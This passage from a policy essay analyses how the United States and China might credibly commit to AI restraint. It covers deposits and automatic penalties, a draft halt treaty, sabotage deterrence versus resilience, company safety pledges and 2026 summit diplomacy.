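Chips also lose value quickly. In the same week, Trump suggested that the United States might sell China its Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. A deposit of chips would need constant replacement to remain a deterrent.

The host's decision is a weak point because the leader can threaten or bribe whoever has to make it. Patell and Guest therefore also consider penalties that take effect automatically. They cite the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which a report of a serious breach by any participant would bring back United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A veto could therefore not stop the sanctions from returning, whereas Baruch had faced the problem in 1946 that a veto could block punishment. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure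 in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later over Russian and Chinese objections. However, an automatic penalty is only as reliable as the evidence that triggers it, and a rival might forge that evidence.

### When the lead is only in tools

A government with better software for drafting treaties will still need other countries next year, so it cannot ignore their anger. The most it can gain by cheating is better terms in a few agreements. Penalties that look far too small to deter a bid for world domination may therefore be large enough to deter this kind of cheating.

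Even a sunk cost can help show that a leader is honest if the leader expects to negotiate repeatedly. Suppose that each honest negotiation using its tools is worth 3 to the leader, and that cheating adds 2. An honest leader gets 15 from five negotiations, while one that cheats in the first and is never trusted again gets 5. If each first had to spend 10 on having an independent laboratory test its tools, only the honest leader would come out ahead. But if the others didn't discover the cheating until the end of the third negotiation, both leaders would get 15, and paying for the laboratory would not show which one was honest. A seven-month lead may also be too short for five negotiations, so the honest leader would have to expect others to keep using its tools after they had caught up.

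Cheating with tools is much harder to detect than an attempt to destroy a country, so the deposit must exceed the gain from cheating. If cheating would bring the leader $500 million and the other side has a one in four chance of proving it, the deposit must be at least $2 billion. At this scale, money would work as well as chips, because a lead in negotiating tools would not make $2 billion trivial to the leader. The follower could hold the deposit until the talks were over and the secrets disclosed in them were out of date.

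The table shows how Patell and Guest's five mechanisms might apply to a lead of this kind. The examples are inferences, because Patell and Guest do not discuss this case.

| Mechanism | A form it could take | Would an exploiter copy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | A public promise not to search confidential submissions for use elsewhere | Yes, but it might keep the promise if exposure would cost it later deals |
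| Sunk costs | Paying for an independent laboratory to test the tools | Only if it expected to cheat several times before anyone noticed |
| Installment costs | Paying other countries' auditors every year | Yes, if cheating brought in more than the payments |
| Reducible costs | A cash deposit that a third country returns after the talks | Yes, if it thought that nobody could prove a breach |
| Foreclosure guarantee | A copy of the model that the other side runs on its own computers | No, unless it had hidden a bias in the copy |

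A copy is the most convincing of these offers because the leader cannot withdraw it or see what the other side types into it. It does not need to be the newest model. The follower could compare the copy's advice with that of an open-weight model from another country, which would make it riskier for the leader to hide a bias in the copy.

A follower may still be hard to satisfy because it loses little by refusing a treaty. Suppose an honest deal is worth 2 to the follower, and cheating by the leader would leave it 5 worse off than the honest deal. By the same reasoning as before, the follower should sign if it thinks the chance of cheating is 40 percent or less. If the honest deal were worth only 0.5, the limit would fall to 10 percent, which is stricter than in the example of the decisive advantage. A leader in tools therefore has to offer the follower a worthwhile deal and make promises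 that it will keep.

A short lead also leaves less time for intentions to change. Most governments will still be in office seven months later, although the company that supplies the model may have changed its policy.

### The order of steps in a new draft treaty

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers fear that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Their draft treaty of November 2025 would have the United States and China lead a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI development. Scher and colleagues describe one possible route in six stages, which they call a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation. The first four stages determine who takes which risks, and the last two cover safety research during the halt and the eventual building of superintelligence.

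| Stage | What both countries do | What each holds if the process stops there |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Renounce some uses of AI, including first use of AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other vital systems, and start to track chips | Everything it had before |
| Disclosure | Report each year, in confidence, on their most consequential AI systems and the location and capacity of data centres, and announce large training runs in advance | Its models and chips, and a list of the other's data centres |
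| Trials of verification | Negotiate limits and test ways to check how chips are used | Its models and chips, and better knowledge of how the other uses its own |
| Limits | Stop training above a fixed amount of computing and place large groups of chips under monitoring | Its existing models, with its chips under inspection |

As in 1946, countries would disclose information before limits took effect. But the Baruch Plan would have opened Soviet territory while the United States kept a weapon the Soviet Union lacked. With AI, both countries have data centres, models and chips, so each can withhold its next report if the other does. The disclosures should also reveal less new information than opening Soviet territory would have, because satellites can already find the largest data centres and the reports would leave out the models and the algorithms behind them.

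These steps carry risks, because a list of data centres can also be used as a list of targets. Moscow had a similar fear about a survey of its uranium mines. If the process stopped after the second stage, the country with better missiles and cyberweapons would have gained more from the exchange.

The limits would apply to both sides at once, so neither country would have to disarm years before the other. Monitoring would start with the largest sites because they pose the most danger. It would cover every group of more than 10,000 H100s, or their equivalent, from the day the treaty took effect, groups of more than 1,000 by the tenth day, and groups of more than 100 by the hundredth. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 10,000 chips could reach the treaty's limit on training in a little over a day, while 100 would need almost four months.

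The draft also handles the veto differently. The United States and China would be the first members of a council that can amend the treaty only by consensus, so neither could change the terms over the other's objection. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could act against it, using force as a last resort, and the others would agree not to interfere. In 1946, Baruch's critics had expected enforcement to work in much the same way, with or without a veto.

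To leave, a member would have to give a year's notice and, under supervision, remove or permanently disable its large groups of chips and its chip-making equipment. The commentary on the draft mentions stronger measures, such as switches that let each country shut down the other's chips for good, or data centres in third countries that could confiscate them. The last of these is close to Patell and Guest's deposit, except that both sides would make one.

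Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan, but the plan might preserve that lead in negotiating tools. Countries could keep running the models they already had, and none would gain access to another country's models without its permission. The United States would therefore keep its best tools, while the treaty would forbid China to train better ones. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask for access to some of the American models before agreeing to the limits. Without that access, the treaty would give the leader the lock-in that Ikenberry describes and offer the follower only its own safety in return.

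### Sabotage or resilience

A treaty of this kind assumes that rivals can reassure each other. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) deny that promises could do this, writing that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". Russia, for example, would take no comfort from an American promise of peaceful use. Hendrycks and Khoja instead expect countries to threaten each other's AI projects with sabotage, from interfering with training runs to attacking data centres. They want to turn these threats into a stable system called mutual assured AI malfunction, in which each side would warn the other what would provoke it, escalate gradually and leave its own projects visible and vulnerable. They hope the threat of sabotage would eventually push both sides into accepting inspections.

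In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, a researcher at the American research organisation RAND, finds the threats unconvincing. He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. Neither would know enough about the other's progress to choose the right moment, so both would constantly fear a mistaken attack. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. The United States would also watch foreign progress closely, keep up its own progress, and avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggest it wants to subjugate others.

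Most of his plan does not depend on trust, because he accepts that the two countries have too little of it for promises to solve the problem. His main safeguard is resilience, which includes better-protected infrastructure, dispersed data centres and a society that can keep functioning during an attack. A country that could survive a betrayal would have less reason to strike first. He compares this to the Cold War, when each side could retaliate even after a surprise attack.

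The two proposals conflict over data centres. Mazarr wants to conceal, disperse and defend them. Hendrycks and Khoja worry that a rival could see such measures as a drastic escalation, because a project that nobody can stop is more frightening. Which advice is better depends on how suddenly one country could gain an advantage. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small and uneven steps, so no country would face a single moment of total defeat. Hendrycks and Khoja think AI systems that do AI research by themselves could put one country far ahead within months or a few years. Mazarr concedes that a single dramatic threshold could change his conclusion.

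Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that no rival would trust its survival to a promise alone, and Stalin's response in 1946 fits their view. But Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja never consider whether a state could deliberately build trust. Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma also allows for cooperation. Even a sabotage agreement needs some trust, since each side has to believe that the other will refrain from sabotage as long as neither crosses the agreed lines.

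Mazarr's approach clearly fits negotiating tools better. A follower can make itself resilient at little expense by checking every draft with a model on its own computers, keeping its lowest acceptable terms out of others' systems and insisting on time to read. The leader then has less restraint to prove, because the follower would lose less if the leader acted in bad faith.

### What companies promised in 2026

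Leading AI companies have tried restraint themselves. Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but rewrote this policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The new condition makes some sense, because a company that stops while its rivals continue may achieve little except falling behind. But leads between companies have lately lasted about seven weeks, so the condition may rarely be met. The episode also illustrates both of Patell and Guest's obstacles on a small scale. Anthropic stood to lose more by pausing as competition grew, and the people who had made the promise were free to change it, with only the company's reputation to deter them.

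In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei called for slower AI development. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that he proposed outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the embedded evaluators without waiting for others, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match that commitment.

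Embedded evaluators are more useful than another statement of good intentions because they make it harder for a company to break a promise secretly. A company that planned to cheat might still accept evaluators if it could choose friendly ones, keep them away from certain projects or end their contracts. Their value to a suspicious outsider depends on who can dismiss them and whether they can publish their findings without the company's permission. Some would probably have to come from abroad to reassure a foreign government.

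On 29 September Trump and six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit reported that it was voluntary and legally unenforceable, and that Trump called it "morally binding". A company that intended to ignore the accord would have lost nothing by signing it. The auditors could matter more than the signatures if they publish unwelcome findings. But the accord is between American companies and an American president, and it gives foreign governments no way to complain.

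### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Governments have moved more slowly. At their September 2026 summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are almost identical apart from the dialogue's name. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

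The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, and that he wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". This resembles the first two stages of Scher and colleagues' scenario. It requires little of either country, so it is easy to begin, but also easy for an exploiter to join. An incident channel can still be valuable, because both governments want to avoid an accidental war, whatever else they intend.

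Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) adds his statement that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Rediff also quotes a more general account from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, which said Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and ensure that AI "remains under human control".

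The pledge would be very hard to check, because an outsider cannot easily tell whether an officer weighed a decision or merely approved what the software recommended. Each country also has its own reasons to keep its generals in charge, so a country that keeps the pledge gives up little and reveals little about its restraint in anything else.

American actions that week were less reassuring. The new chip rule took effect on the day of the summit. China's commerce ministry had already expressed strong dissatisfaction and threatened countermeasures, though HeadTopics notes that China's official account of the meeting did not mention chips. At the Asia-Pacific summit the same day, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), Trump called the United States the world leader in the technology and said that it opposed "any form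 of globalist regulation". A leader that rejects common rules in advance has ruled out Ikenberry's third option, which is to institutionalise its position. Trump's suggestion of selling China Blackwell chips once better ones exist is not much of a concession either, because China would get access only after the advantage had gone.

China has made a more generous offer, at least on paper. In July Xi told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices" and promised to help developing countries build their own capabilities. At a later summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies, he proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform.

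Open models are a believable gift because the receiver can keep its copy. They also suit a country that is behind, because every good free model reduces what the leader can charge for its own. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts see open models as a way to gain influence over the world's AI networks. The offer does not show how China would behave if it led, because it would then have more to lose by publishing its best work. The shared platform would be easier to take back than the models, since whoever runs a cloud service can switch it off.

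Neither government has yet made a significant concession to the other. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the two presidents are expected to meet again in Miami in December. They could try a small exchange there, in which each government lets the other's specialists test one unreleased model and publish the results. Both would give up some secrecy, and each could stop as soon as the other did.
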